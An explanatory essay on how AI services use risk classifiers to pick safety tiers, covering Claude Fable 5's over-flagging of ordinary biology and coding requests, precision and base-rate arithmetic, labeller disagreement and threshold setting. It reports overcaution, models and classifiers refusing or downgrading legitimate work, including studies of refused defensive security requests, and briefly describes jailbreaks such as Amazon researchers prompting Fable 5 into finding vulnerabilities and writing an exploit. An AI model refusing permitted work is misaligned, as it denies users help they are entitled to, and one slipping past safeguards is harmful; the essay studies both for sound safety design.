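# When risk classifiers decide which safety rules apply to an AI request

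## How a classifier comes to choose the rules

A risk classifier is an automated model that scores a request, conversation or account for risk, and the score determines which safety rules apply. AI companies run these classifiers on live traffic because their strongest models can help with dangerous work, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, while most users don't want that kind of help. Depending on the score, a user may get the full answer, a slower one, an answer from a weaker model, or no answer.

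In June 2026, a user asked Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic had just released, whether mitochondria are "the powerhouse of the cell". According to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026), the user got no answer, only a pop-up warning that the model's safety measures flag most messages on cybersecurity or biology and "may flag safe, normal content as well". The pop-up directed the user to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

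Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes a more serious case. He maintains a widely used program for analysing RNA sequencing data, and he had written a detailed plan for translating it into another programming language. Fable 5 immediately flagged the plan and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The task was entirely software engineering, so the genomics vocabulary probably triggered the flag.

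In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately blocked nearly every biology query at launch and expected many false alarms, so neither flag was a malfunction in the usual sense. An August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, and the mitochondria question would probably go through today.

### From score to rule

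Both requests went through a sequence that most of these systems share. The classifier gives the input a score, roughly a number for how dangerous it looks. A score above the developer's threshold puts the case in a stricter tier, meaning a risk category with its own set of rules, and the tier determines what the user gets. The classifier computes the score, but people at the company chose the tiers, the threshold and the consequences beforehand.

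A classifier often reads more than the user's message. Anthropic's classifiers run on every request and also check whatever else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A flag can therefore come from text that the user never typed.

To build its biology classifier, Anthropic writes rules for which content is in scope, develops training data from those rules, and trains a smaller model on the data to produce the score. For the August update, the company rewrote the rules to define the exceptions for benign uses in more detail, got feedback from experts, and retrained the classifier.

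OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers three models, describes the steps more fully. A fast topical classifier first determines only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a second model, the "safety reasoner", which determines where the response falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In the two larger models, further classifiers track activations, the numbers inside the network as it produces text. These classifiers can pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs. The answer then either resumes or stops for good.

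This arrangement is a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a more accurate second stage. A question about mitochondria should trigger a topical classifier because it is about biology, and the second stage should then let it through. Fable 5's biology rule at launch seems to have come much closer to applying to any request about biology.

What happens above the threshold differs from service to service. The main forms in use are these:

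- Under fallback, a less capable model answers the flagged request. Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 hand flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and tell the user so.
- Slower extra checks hold the answer back while another automated check runs. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* assures users that such a notice does not by itself mean they have broken a policy.
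- A stricter refusal boundary makes the model itself decline more. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to cover a broader range of dual-use risks (those of requests that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes) for users flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
- A teen mode applies to accounts that the service predicts belong to minors. In ChatGPT it further restricts sexual content and gore for users whom OpenAI believes may be under 18.
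- Outright refusal leaves the user with no answer from any model. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 treat attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning this way, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

Whether the system sends a flagged request to another model or refuses it matters a great deal to a user flagged by mistake. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from the testing firm Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers flagged, and 55.56% when each flagged question counted as a failure. The difference comes from flagged questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so the classifiers must have flagged more than a third of the exam. A user would hardly have noticed the flags when Opus 4.8 stepped in, but the model would have looked mediocre at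 science if it had refused those questions.

### Request, conversation, account

A request classifier judges one message together with the material attached to it. Because some dangerous projects look harmless in each individual message, OpenAI also runs systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. A verdict on one request can also affect the rest of the conversation. After Fable 5 falls back to Opus, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that the same safeguards may trigger again if the original message is still in the conversation.

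An account's classification depends on its accumulated history. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company applies the more conservative refusal boundary to accounts assessed as higher risk. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page on extra checks said that a high volume of risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests could, for a time, trigger the slower checks on every request from the account, whatever its topic. The current version doesn't describe that rule.

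When a company builds its own product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI also watches whether the company as a whole repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if the company does not label its end users individually, a few suspicious users can cause all of them to lose access, at least temporarily.

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these units it counts. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, and the figure includes correct flags as well as wrong ones, so readers cannot calculate the false positive rate for requests from it without more data.

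### The running example

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 belong in the strictest tier. Its classifier flags 95% of those 100 and 0.05% of the rest. These numbers will stay fixed.

These figures are plausible. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, on test sets its staff had deliberately made difficult. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked for such instructions in about a year. That count covers only one kind of harm and presumably only the users OpenAI noticed, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that 100 a day is, if anything, a high figure for requests of that kind.

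One day's traffic then looks like this:

| | Truly strictest tier | Truly lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 (true positives) | about 5,000 (false positives) | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | about 9,994,900 (true negatives) | about 9,994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

A false positive is a low-risk request that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a high-risk request that it misses. The other terms are ratios of cells in the table:

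- Recall is the share of truly high-risk cases that the classifier flags: 95 of 100, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly low-risk cases that it flags: about 5,000 of 9,999,900, or 0.05%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly high-risk: 95 of about 5,095, or about 1.9%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly high-risk: 100 of 10 million, or 0.001%.

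The threshold determines which row a request falls in. If the developer lowers it, more requests from both columns fall in the top row, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Developers may do this knowingly and accept a safety margin of probably benign requests above the threshold.

The classifier's precision is low because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. About 53 of every 54 flags fall on someone who did nothing dangerous, even though the classifier leaves 99.95% of harmless requests alone. There are about 100,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one, and flagging 0.05% of them produces about 50 false alarms. Detecting dangerous requests more reliably doesn't reduce that number.

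In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, most flags are wrong whenever $f$ is larger than $r \times b$. In the running example, $r \times b$ is 0.00095%, and the false positive rate is about 53 times that. For half of its flags to be correct, the service would have to cut its false positives from 5,000 a day to 95. Perfect recall would catch all 100 dangerous requests but raise precision only from 1.9% to just under 2%.

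Precision therefore describes the traffic as much as the classifier. Here is the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, on four different days:

| Truly strictest-tier requests, of 10 million | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 5,000 | about 0.02% |
| 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | about 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | about 4,995 | about 66% |
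| 100,000 | 95,000 | about 4,950 | about 95% |

A developer who tests a classifier on a collection in which half the examples are dangerous will see a precision above 99.9% and may not expect the much lower precision after release. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful. The example classifier gets about 99.95% of its verdicts right, but a classifier that never flagged anything would get 99.999% right.

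The same arithmetic explains the appeal of a cascade. If the 5,095 flagged requests go to a second stage, that stage faces a pile in which one request in 54 is dangerous, where the first stage faced one in 100,000. It can be slow and expensive, because the pile is small, and its flags are far more likely to be right. (This works less well if the two stages tend to make the same mistakes.)

Anthropic's August update offers some evidence that most flags can be wrong in practice. In the company's own testing, the update removed 85% of biology fallbacks, and Anthropic says the new classifier still generally caught the harmful and dual-use requests. If so, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were triggered by requests that the company now considers acceptable, though a few of those removed may have been correct. The figure is also only a lower bound on the share of wrong flags, since Anthropic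 expects some false positives to remain.

The classifier in the running example may be acceptable despite its precision of 1.9%, because its 5,000 false flags a day affect only one request in 2,000. If those flags fell at random, someone who sends 20 requests a day would get one about every 100 days. But they depend on what people ask about. Someone who asks about recipes and holiday plans may never get one, while a virologist may get several in a morning, so the average rate of 0.05% is a poor guide to what either of them experiences. The harm also depends on what a flag triggers. Wrongly suspending 5,000 accounts a day would be far more serious than delaying 5,000 requests by a few seconds.

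### Why developers sort requests at all

A developer could avoid all of these sorting errors by treating everyone alike, either by applying the strictest rules to every request or by not releasing the model.

Applying the strictest rules to every request would hamper a lot of useful work, because so much of it looks like dangerous work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. In the running example, the classifier already catches 95 of the 100 dangerous requests, so putting every request under the strictest rules would stop five more a day but worsen the answers to almost 10 million harmless ones.

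Withholding the model has a similar drawback. Anthropic estimates that holding Fable 5 back until the biology classifier was more precise would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Releasing it with the broad classifier let people in other fields use it immediately. In the more than 95% of sessions without a fallback, they got practically the performance of Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which Anthropic reserved for a small group of vetted organisations. Vetting also sorts requests, but by who is asking instead of what they ask, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use it to restore some specialists' access to capabilities that the classifiers restrict.

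Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it earns money from a model only once people can use it. The drawbacks also affect some users more than others. Patro concluded that Fable 5 was not a useful model for research-level computer science, even if others found it useful. OpenAI concedes that its checks on GPT-6 Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that do not look related to security.

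The five requests that get through raise a harder objection. Anthropic justifies the breadth of its biology classifier by saying that misuse could be catastrophic, but if a single miss could be catastrophic, that also seems to be a reason not to release the model at all. The companies reply that a single miss rarely is. OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who gets past one will fail at another. The strength of this argument depends on whether the misses are independent. If each dangerous request has its own 5% chance of slipping through, someone who needs ten such answers has almost no chance of getting them all. But if one phrasing works every time, the chain offers much less protection than the 95% catch rate implies.

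## Defining the tiers and what counts as an error

In the running example, 100 of the day's 10 million requests truly belong in the strictest tier. Counting them requires a written rule for which requests belong there, and a different rule would give a different count for the same traffic.

Suppose the company widens the strictest tier to include requests to find security holes in software. On the day in question, 3,000 of these requests arrive, and the classifier already flags 2,000 of them. Those 2,000 flags were false positives under the old rule but are correct under the new one, while the other 1,000 requests become misses.

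| | Original rule | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|
| Truly strictest tier | 100 | 3,100 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 2,095 |
| False flags | about 5,000 | about 3,000 |
| Recall | 95% | about 68% |
| Precision | about 1.9% | about 41% |

Users sent the same requests in both columns, and the classifier returned the same verdicts.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

In July 2026 Anthropic published the rules behind the classifiers that guard Fable 5 against misuse in cybersecurity. They sort requests into four categories:

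| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, evading detection, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (mock attacks to test a system's security), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until the company can better limit access to known good actors |
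| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The prohibited category covers requests that help attackers far more than defenders. The company concedes that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading detection, but prohibits them anyway because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks. The high-risk dual-use category covers everyday work for security professionals. Only context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones, mainly who is doing the work and with whose permission.

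Some of the distinctions between tiers are very fine. Reverse engineering malware is classed as benign and debugging it as prohibited, though a user might begin either task by pasting in the same malicious program. Errors in the low-risk category are hard to count because the company intends to allow many of these requests and block many others, so one can't tell from the published rules whether a particular block is a mistake.

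Finding vulnerabilities falls into two of the categories, and fixing simple ones falls into a third. Which category applied was the central question in a dispute in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's own tests then showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so it classed the behaviour as routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

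### Three faults behind one complaint

Consider a developer who pastes in a program she wrote herself, explains that it crashes on certain files, and asks the model to find the bug. The service flags her request and hands it to a weaker model. She would call this a false positive, but any of three things may have gone wrong:

- **The policy draws the line badly.** Perhaps the written rule puts every search for memory errors in the strict tier. The people who labelled the test data and the classifier then both followed the rule, and her case enters the statistics as a correct flag. Only a new rule would help her.
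- **The reference label is wrong.** The rule allows debugging, but a labeller mistook crash analysis for exploit writing. If the classifier flags the request, its verdict matches the label and again counts as correct. If it lets the request through, the statistics record a miss.
- **The classifier departs from the label.** The rule allows the request, the labeller marked it harmless, and the classifier flagged it anyway. This is the only one of the three faults that the measured false positive rate includes.

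A company can therefore report a very low false positive rate while its users complain constantly, and both may be right. A low rate is weak evidence that the policy is sensible or the labels are accurate.

If the developer's request falls inside the safety margin, the flag still counts as a false positive, and Anthropic calls it one. But the flag results from where the company set the cut-off, and the classifier may be working as intended.

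### How written rules produce labels

Anthropic calls the written rules behind its classifiers a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how such rules become labelled examples. Its example constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, then train the classifier on the result.

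An example's label thus comes mostly from the category that the model was writing for. People don't have to judge each case, but a badly drawn rule will produce thousands of bad labels. The harmless rules on the list matter as much as the harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues found that adding harmless rules significantly improved the classifier, presumably because it then had harmless as well as harmful examples to learn from. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea more deliberately. Its constitution names legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism and victim support, and is used to build benign examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones.

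A rule can also cover harmless cases by design. Sharma and colleagues instructed their input classifier to flag every conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the encoded message. They did this because a classifier that checks only the model's answers can't recognise a dangerous answer in a code it can't read. Under this rule, a harmless puzzle in a simple letter-shifting code counts as a true positive when it is flagged, so blocking it doesn't add to the false positive rate.

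Rewriting the rules changes which flags count as errors. The flag on the mitochondria question was roughly what Anthropic intended at launch, but under the August update's rules it would be an error. That update changed both the constitution and the classifier. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks therefore reflects rules that cover fewer requests, and perhaps also a classifier that applies them better. Anthropic could separate the two effects by scoring the old classifier's verdicts against the new rules.

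*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) provides some evidence on how much wording matters. The researchers gave language models a written safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, and asked whether the actions were safe or unsafe. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one on the same risks, four small models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. All but one of these changes went in the expected direction.

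That is how a judge should behave, but some models also changed their verdicts when the researchers reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators had certified as equivalent. In most of the models, the rewording with the largest effect was moving the exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front. It changed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one larger model they tested, showed no such increase over reruns, so this weakness may fade as judges improve. For now, a company that lets a small model label its test data should record the exact policy text along with the labels.

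### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Even with a perfect constitution, some errors would remain. A request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities might come from the company that owns the code or from someone who stole it. If both send the same text, a classifier that reads only the text must give both the same verdict, and one verdict will be wrong.

Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on given data the Bayes error. In the notation of *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) it is

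$$E_{x}\left[1 - \max_{c}\, p(y = c \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the classifier's input and $y$ is the true label. The classifier with the lowest possible error rate picks the more probable label for each input, and it is wrong whenever the other label applies. If 99 defenders and one attacker send identical text, it labels all 100 requests "harmless", which gives an error rate of 1% but always misses the attacker. The lowest overall error rate is therefore not a sensible goal for a safety classifier. To catch the attacker, the developer has to flag the 99 defenders too.

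Suppose that 10 of the 100 dangerous requests in the running example each share their exact wording with 100 harmless ones. A classifier could catch the other 90 without flagging any of those harmless requests. To reach 95% recall, it must also flag five of the shared wordings, which means flagging 500 harmless requests. More training data or a larger model would not reduce that number.

Users could try to supply the missing facts themselves, but an attacker can type "I'm authorised to do this" as easily as a defender can. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams had made while defending live systems in a US competition, so all of them were known to be legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation or the competition, against 11.6% of the rest. Removing those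 statements from the prompts cut the refusal rate on the same tasks to 13.7%. The models date from 2024 and refused requests themselves, without a separate classifier. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about current services, but claims in a prompt are still hard to verify.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, recommend ignoring the stated purpose and grading the technical work requested. They report that three leading models refused a request with one preamble and carried it out with another, although both versions asked for the same actions. Their own scheme grades requests on five properties, including how much harm the action could do and how often legitimate users would ask for it. Another property is how much of an attack the model would carry out, and the bug request can be placed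 at any of its four levels:

1. Looking for syntax errors in a private codebase contributes nothing to an attack.
2. Looking for common security vulnerabilities contributes a little.
3. Writing an exploit for each vulnerability does a meaningful part of the attacker's work.
4. Finding targets on the internet and running the exploits against them does nearly all of it.

Labellers can assign a grade like this from the text. It doesn't distinguish the burglar from the owner, because both requests sit at the second level. The researchers acknowledge that it also misses an attacker who splits a project into many requests that each look minor.

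Reducing the remaining error requires information from outside the request, such as identity checks on users. A developer can also change what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users get only specific outputs, such as a patch, instead of direct access to the model.

### The Entanglement Wall

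Most lookalike requests differ at least slightly in wording, so a good enough classifier could tell many of them apart. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether activation probes can do this. These probes are simple classifiers that convert a language model's activations, as it reads a request, into a single risk score.

Schwarz trained one probe for each of five open-weight models, on 100 clearly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and set each probe's threshold so that about 95% of a separate batch of harmful requests scored above it. Schwarz then ran two tests without readjusting the probes or their thresholds. The broad test mixed 320 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a collection designed to catch classifiers that overreact to alarming words. The harder test used matched pairs, in which a harmful and a legitimate request share a topic and similar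 phrasing but ask for different actions. For example, one request might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other for help adapting it for an attack. Schwarz had language models draft 450 pairs, reviewed them all by hand, and used 70 for the main test.

| | Broad test | 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
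| Harmless requests blocked | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

(AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.)

The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. A developer who had run only the broad test would have expected almost no false positives. Simple classifiers based on word or character patterns also did well on the broad test, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, but scored close to chance on the pairs. A classifier can therefore score high on the broad test using vocabulary alone.

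The probes detected something about harm beyond the topic. Within a pair, the harmful request got the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. But harmless requests from some pairs scored above harmful ones from others, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate stayed between 23% and 33%. More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

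Training on matched pairs helped far more. In the three models where Schwarz tried it, the average error on pairs held out from training fell to between 4% and 11%. Much of the failure therefore came from the training data, and developers can reduce it by including harmless counterparts of harmful requests. These error rates don't include the missing-context problem, because Schwarz labelled the action requested in the text and did not test whether the person was authorised.

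Caution about the exact numbers is warranted because the pairs are synthetic, one person assigned all the labels, and only three of the five probes met every criterion that Schwarz had fixed in advance for calling the result a "wall". The results also matter less where a probe's flag only triggers a further check, as in GPT-5.6, provided that check can separate the twins.

### When labellers disagree

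A second reviewer would probably have changed some of Schwarz's labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel prompts from an existing safety dataset, choosing prompts that were hard for an automated classifier to place. Where more than one person labelled a prompt, agreement on whether it was harmful or safe had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The new labels matched the dataset's original ones on only 72% of prompts. Although these prompts were chosen to be difficult, classifiers make most of their mistakes on prompts like these.

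Disagreement of this kind can badly distort an error estimate when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose reviewers label the running example's whole day of traffic. They recognise all 100 dangerous requests but also mark 0.1% of the harmless ones as dangerous, which adds about 10,000 false labels. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', it flags 95 of the 100 and only about 5 of the 10,000. Its measured recall is then 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%, when its true recall is 95%. If reviewers and classifier tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both react to the word "exploit", those mistakes count as correct flags and the classifier looks better than it is. Correcting for these effects statistically requires an estimate of how often the reviewers are wrong.

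In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons why labellers disagree. They studied 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated by 123 people, and fitted a simple model of the rules each person seemed to follow. Some raters had misread the task and marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others disagreed because the policy didn't specify whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of refusing. Groups of raters also differed in ways that seem to reflect what people value.

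Labellers may disagree because they misread the task, which clearer instructions fix, or because the policy has a gap, which calls for a new rule. If their values differ, someone has to choose whose judgement counts. The usual practice of taking a majority vote hides the cause of the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some replies that the majority had labelled safe. Training a classifier on the majority's labels would leave out those objections.

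Labellers also need to know whether they are judging the request or the whole exchange. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of 6,000 prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509, about 8% of the total, led any of seven models to give a harmful response. A classifier that lets the other malicious prompts through makes thousands of errors if labellers judge the request, but none if they judge the exchange. Labellers can still disagree when they are judging the same thing. Two people in this study labelled the same set of exchanges, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103.

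### A baseline that moves

A correct label can also go out of date. Along with its four categories, Anthropic proposed a 0-to-4 scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The rating depends partly on capability gain, meaning how far the model's output takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021.

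If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the scale would have rated the jailbreak as severe. A jailbreak that produces the same output today is rated 0, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding moves in the same way, since it depends on what other widely available models can find. A request can change category as soon as a competitor releases a better model. Blocking what anyone can get elsewhere hampers defenders and barely slows attackers, which is a good argument for this approach. But the baseline includes the company's own models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8, among others, when it checked whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. If every developer measures risk against what is already on the market, each release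 makes the next one look less dangerous, even if the total help available to attackers keeps growing.

Reference labels used to measure errors therefore need a date. A classifier that lets through a request to check a server for Log4Shell today would score a miss against a test set labelled in December 2021.

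## Setting the thresholds

Once the written rules define the strictest tier, the developer has to decide how probable it must be that a request belongs in that tier for the strict rules to apply. A classifier's estimates are rarely certain, so almost any threshold will restrict some harmless requests and let some dangerous ones through.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is truly high-risk, given the classifier's input. A false positive has loss $c_{FP}$, a miss has loss $c_{FN}$, and a correct decision has zero loss.

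Strict treatment is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Lax treatment is a mistake only if the request is dangerous, so its expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. The strict rules are the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If missing a harmful request is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the developer should restrict requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. The developer should then restrict even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless, because a 0.1% chance of harm is about ten times the threshold.

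Here are three policies for the running example, with costs counted in false flags:

| Policy | Misses | False flags | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Use the classifier | 5 | about 5,000 | about 55,000 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,999,900 | 9,999,900 |

Using the classifier is by far the cheapest option. Only 1.9% of the requests it flags are dangerous, but that is about 190 times the limit. Among the requests it doesn't flag, about one in two million is dangerous, which is far below the limit.

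A developer who can't say whether a miss is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as a false flag should still use this classifier. It is better than flagging nothing if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false flag, and better than flagging everything unless a miss is more than about two million times as bad.

The exact threshold depends more closely on how harmful misses and false flags are. To set it, the developer has to look at the additional requests that each change would flag. Suppose a lower threshold would catch two more dangerous requests a day and flag another 50,000 harmless ones. Two misses are as harmful as 20,000 false flags, so the change would do more harm than good. Overall precision would still be about 0.18%, well above the 0.01% limit, so a developer who checked only that figure would wrongly think the classifier could flag many more requests.

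The rule also requires a true probability, which a classifier's raw score usually isn't. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a new request a score of 0.91. If its scores are accurate for data with that balance, the odds of harm in such data would be about ten to one. But the running example has about 100,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one, so the odds are about ten to 100,000, or one to 10,000. That is roughly the level at which the strict rules should start, so the cut-off score should be about 0.91. If dangerous requests became ten times as common, the cut-off would drop to about 0.5.

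Different treatments need different thresholds because the harm from a false positive depends on what happens to the user. Suppose that wrongly suspending an account is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly sending one request to a weaker model, and that a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful suspension. The threshold for suspension then rises to about a 9% chance that the flag is right. A flag with a 1.9% chance of being right would justify sending the request to a weaker model but not suspending the account.

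In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a version of the cost rule for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. False positives on ordinary prompts had ten times the weight of missed attacks, which looks like the opposite of the priorities assumed above.

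The weights apply to rates, however, and harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. In the running example, one percentage point of the false positive rate is about 100,000 requests, while one point of the miss rate is a single request. If those 100,000 false flags matter ten times as much as that one miss, then one miss matters as much as 10,000 false flags, the same ratio as above. Google's traffic may well have a different base rate, and the ratio would then differ too.

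### Capping one error rate

Developers often know neither the costs nor the base rate well. The Neyman-Pearson approach, which takes its name from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, avoids the need for either. The developer sets a limit $\alpha$ on one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible:

$$\text{maximise recall} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{false positive rate} \le \alpha$$

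In principle, the best solution is to rank requests by how much more common they are among dangerous requests than among harmless ones, then flag from the top until the false positive rate reaches the limit. The cost rule uses the same ranking and differs only in where it stops flagging.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers led by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, describes a successor to the 2025 system trained from written constitutions. The researchers set the thresholds of most of their classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They could then compare designs by how many attacks each one stopped at the same refusal rate.

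A developer can also fix recall at a chosen level and minimise false positives. Schwarz set the probes' thresholds roughly this way, and the probes then blocked most of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. Fixing recall makes sense when a policy requires a certain level of protection, but it doesn't limit how many legitimate requests are blocked.

The cost rule suits a service that can estimate its base rate and roughly how bad each kind of mistake is. A cap on false positives suits one with a fixed capacity, such as a team that can review 5,000 flags a day. It also helps when the base rate is unknown or changes quickly. But the cap stays the same even when it perhaps shouldn't. If an attack campaign raised the number of dangerous requests from 100 to 10,000 a day, a developer using the cost rule would set a much lower threshold, while one with a 0.05% cap would change nothing.

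A cap on false flags still implies a judgment about how bad a missed dangerous request is compared with a false flag. If accepting the last 1,000 false flags under the cap lets the classifier catch one more dangerous request, the developer has in effect judged that a miss is at least as bad as 1,000 false flags. It is worth calculating that figure and asking whether anyone would defend it.

Under either approach, a threshold may work badly on traffic unlike the data used to set it. The systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's production traffic, below the 0.1% they refused on WildChat. But Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for the Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested the probes on harmless coding requests padded with entire codebases. One probe flagged about 1% of the short harmless prompts and 82% of the long ones.

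### The safety margin

Under the cost rule, a developer who sets a safety margin chooses to flag requests that are probably harmless but whose chance of harm exceeds the limit. With a cost ratio of 10,000, these are the requests with a 0.01% to 50% chance of being harmful. They can therefore make up most of the requests a classifier flags.

Anthropic similarly describes its margin as covering requests with "some small chance of being harmful", but gives no numbers. It justifies its broad biology blocks by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, which is an application of the cost rule. But it has published neither a cost ratio nor a target recall, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is as wide as its own reasoning requires.

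The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow behaviour. A jailbreak that gets a request just past the edge of a wide margin probably gives the user something harmless, while the same jailbreak could unlock something dangerous if there were no margin.

Fable 5's margin changed several times during 2026:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reported effect |
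|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launched Fable 5 with an unusually wide cybersecurity margin and almost all biology blocked | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Added a cybersecurity classifier | More flags on harmless coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
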